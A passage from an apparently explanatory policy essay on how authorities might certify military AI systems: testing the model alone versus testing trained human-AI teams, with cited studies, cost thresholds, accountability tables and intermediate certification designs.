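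The third advantage of certifying the model alone is that one test can be reused. Suppose ten products contain the same language model and each has three groups of users. Certifying every team would require 30 trials, while one test of the model could inform decisions about all ten products. If someone later found a flaw that the test had missed, the authority could warn every buyer at once.

Team testing also depends on testing the model alone. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that judging whether operators rely on a system appropriately requires a baseline for how it performs. Tests of larger systems may also be too imprecise to detect small effects. The paper cites a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation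 between runs.

### Where a model certificate falls short

Engineers usually test parts first, then test only what is new when they combine them. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that a part behaves much the same after assembly. After reviewing 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues conclude that AI agents weaken this assumption. Agents may choose their own sources and tools, remember earlier work, and act on messages written by other agents rather than by testers.

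In one scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound by itself, so each agent would pass if tested separately, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Staff officers might once have noticed the conflict while talking to each other.

A certificate can also change how people behave. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing, but decided at random whether the advice was right. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested.

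That is sensible if the testing is relevant to the task at hand. But a laboratory's model certificate could have the same effect on an analyst whose work the laboratory never examined. The certificate should therefore state prominently which tasks the tests covered and that they did not involve users.

### Objections to testing teams

The most obvious difficulty with certifying the team is the number of combinations. Forty pilots, five tasks and four kinds of weather make 800, before anyone updates the software. No authority could test them all, but it could test a good sample of trained pilots and certify the system for use by the whole population of them, as drug regulators approve a drug for a population of patients after trials on a sample.

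Riedl and Weidmann found that people who worked well with AI on questions it could answer alone also tended to do so on questions it could not, with a correlation of 0.80. They found no sign that particular people gained unusually more on easy or hard questions. If the same is true of pilots, testers can sample pilots and tasks without trying every pairing. Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from air combat, so the authority should check by testing some pilots on several kinds of mission. The objection remains strong for a system that adapts heavily to each user, because each pairing is then a somewhat different system.

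In wartime, the losses from delaying an aircraft for a trial can outweigh the expense of the trial itself. Suppose a new aircraft would save one crewed fighter a week, and a team trial takes six weeks. If the aircraft works well, the delay loses six fighters. If it has a serious teaming fault, using it untested loses 20 more fighters than finding the fault first. A trial certain to find the fault is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above about 23%. If a one-week trial would find the same fault, the threshold falls to about 5%. A wartime scheme should therefore have a short trial ready, aimed at the most dangerous faults. Michael Boardman, one of Helmer's co-authors, expects that some testing will have to happen quickly and in the theatre of war.

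Critics also point out that the results soon go out of date. A squadron might replace a third of its pilots in a year, and a software update that makes the model more accurate can still make the team worse. A certificate for a trained population can remain valid when staff change if the newcomers have similar skills and training. Those conditions matter, since in Kahn and colleagues' study the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Training may explain some of this, but the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52%, so they had less reason to change their answers.

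Software certificates also expire, because an agent that stores memories can behave differently after a month even without an update. One method Richard and colleagues discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system and regularly give it some of the live system's inputs. If the two start to produce different results, the authority knows its evidence is going out of date. This check needs no pilots, and the authority could use it to decide when to bring them back for another trial.

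Suppliers may learn to pass any test whose contents they can predict. Software tests are at least as vulnerable to this as team trials, because a fixed set of cases is easy to practise on. In team trials, suppliers could instead coach the participants or design warnings around the planned errors. The authority should recruit the participants, keep the missions secret and replace them regularly. It should also compare trial scores with performance in service, because a widening gap would suggest that suppliers are training for the test.

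A more troubling objection is that a team certificate could help suppliers shift blame to users. After an accident, a supplier could say that the certified team was safe and this particular user performed badly. However, a model certificate allows much the same defence, since the supplier can say that its software passed and the user must be at fault. The best protection is to set a separate limit for each party.

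Suppose the certificate for an analyst's assistant allows it to misjudge at most 10 reports in 100 and requires trained analysts to catch at least 60% of the mistakes. Two agencies then report too many errors:

| Out of 100 reports | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the assistant | 18 | 10 |
| Mistakes that analysts catch | 11 (61%) | 2 (20%) |
| Mistakes that get through | 7 | 8 |

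At the first agency, the analysts met their target but the assistant exceeded its limit, so the supplier is accountable. At the second, the assistant stayed within its limit. Before anyone blames an analyst there, the agency should examine its training and workload, and the supplier should examine the screen. The total number of errors would not have shown this difference between the two agencies.

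The last objection is to the word "teammate", which can suggest that a machine shares responsibility or has good intentions. A young officer may also be slower to overrule a teammate than a tool. Hepworth prefers a model of "decision custodianship", in which algorithms are tools that extend what people can do and people remain responsible. The objection is reasonable, but an authority could drop the word and keep the tests. It could also test the label's effect by telling half the analysts that an assistant is a teammate and the other half that it is a tool, then comparing how many of its mistakes each group catches.

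### Designs between the two

An authority can choose a design between testing only the software and testing every team in full. The following table compares three such designs with model certification.

| Design | What the authority approves | Facts that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Model certificate | The software's performance on stated tasks | Team results closely follow software results, or nobody reviews the output before use |
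| Software test, then team trial | The software first, then its use by a trained population | Users often change the result, and mistakes are costly |
| Interface and training certificate | The display, the controls and the training course | Several models work about equally well behind the same display |
| Assurance case without a certificate | Nothing in general; an official accepts the argument for one particular use | The system changes often, has few users or is too new for agreed tests |

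The second design saves time by running software tests before team trials. Suppose six companies each offer an assistant, and each team trial takes three weeks. If software tests rule out four assistants in a few days, the agency saves 12 weeks of its analysts' time. But the software tests may also reject the best partner. In the earlier example, requiring 92% accuracy would exclude System B. The software stage should therefore be strict about safety and record-keeping but set only a modest minimum for accuracy.

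An authority could also find out whether the second stage is worth keeping by putting the first ten products through both stages, whatever their software scores. If the products ranked in much the same order in the team trials as in the software test, and the trials revealed no new dangers, later products of the same kind might need only the software test with occasional checks. If the order changed a great deal, the authority would have strong evidence for continuing the trials.

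Certifying the interface and training makes sense if the way people work with AI matters more than which model they use. There is some evidence that it does. In one set of experiments that Riedl and Weidmann examined, people who could converse with a model improved even on questions it could not solve alone. In a second set, people saw fixed AI advice and could not discuss it, and the teams did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The tasks also differed between the two sets, so conversation may not explain the whole contrast.

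Feedback may matter as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Human–AI teams tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when people received both explanations and feedback on whether decisions were right. They tended to do worse when people received explanations without feedback. Other differences between the studies could explain this result. But a training course could easily include several hundred old cases with known answers, and a certifier could check that it does.

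An authority could also approve how the work is divided between people and AI. After the X-ray study, its lead researcher, Pranav Rajpurkar, proposed that AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

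The weakness of an interface certificate is that the supplier could put a worse model behind an approved screen. Testers could check how much this matters by trying three models with the same screen and newly trained analysts. If the analysts caught 68%, 71% and 70% of the three models' mistakes, the certificate could reasonably cover similar models that met a separate accuracy limit. If they caught only 41% of the third model's mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes sounded more plausible, each model would need its own trial.

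An assurance case without a certificate suits systems that change too quickly for either approach. Richard and colleagues conclude that present evidence cannot support broad claims about how AI agents will behave in military command, but that narrower claims may be supportable as test methods mature. A broad claim about the assistant would be that it is reliable, while a narrow one would be that analysts who have completed a particular course catch at least 60% of its unsupported judgments in reports on shipping. The assurance case would state when its evidence expires and name the official responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

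Such a case can show gaps that a certificate might conceal, but there is no common pass mark, and a second agency would have to read the whole case before it could use any of the results. The method also requires people who know how to test users. Richard and colleagues assess ten narrow claims but leave out whether operators can supervise the system, partly because testing this requires human trials, which were outside the methods they reviewed. If several agencies wrote cases for similar assistants and settled on the same claims and measures, those could become the requirements for a certificate.
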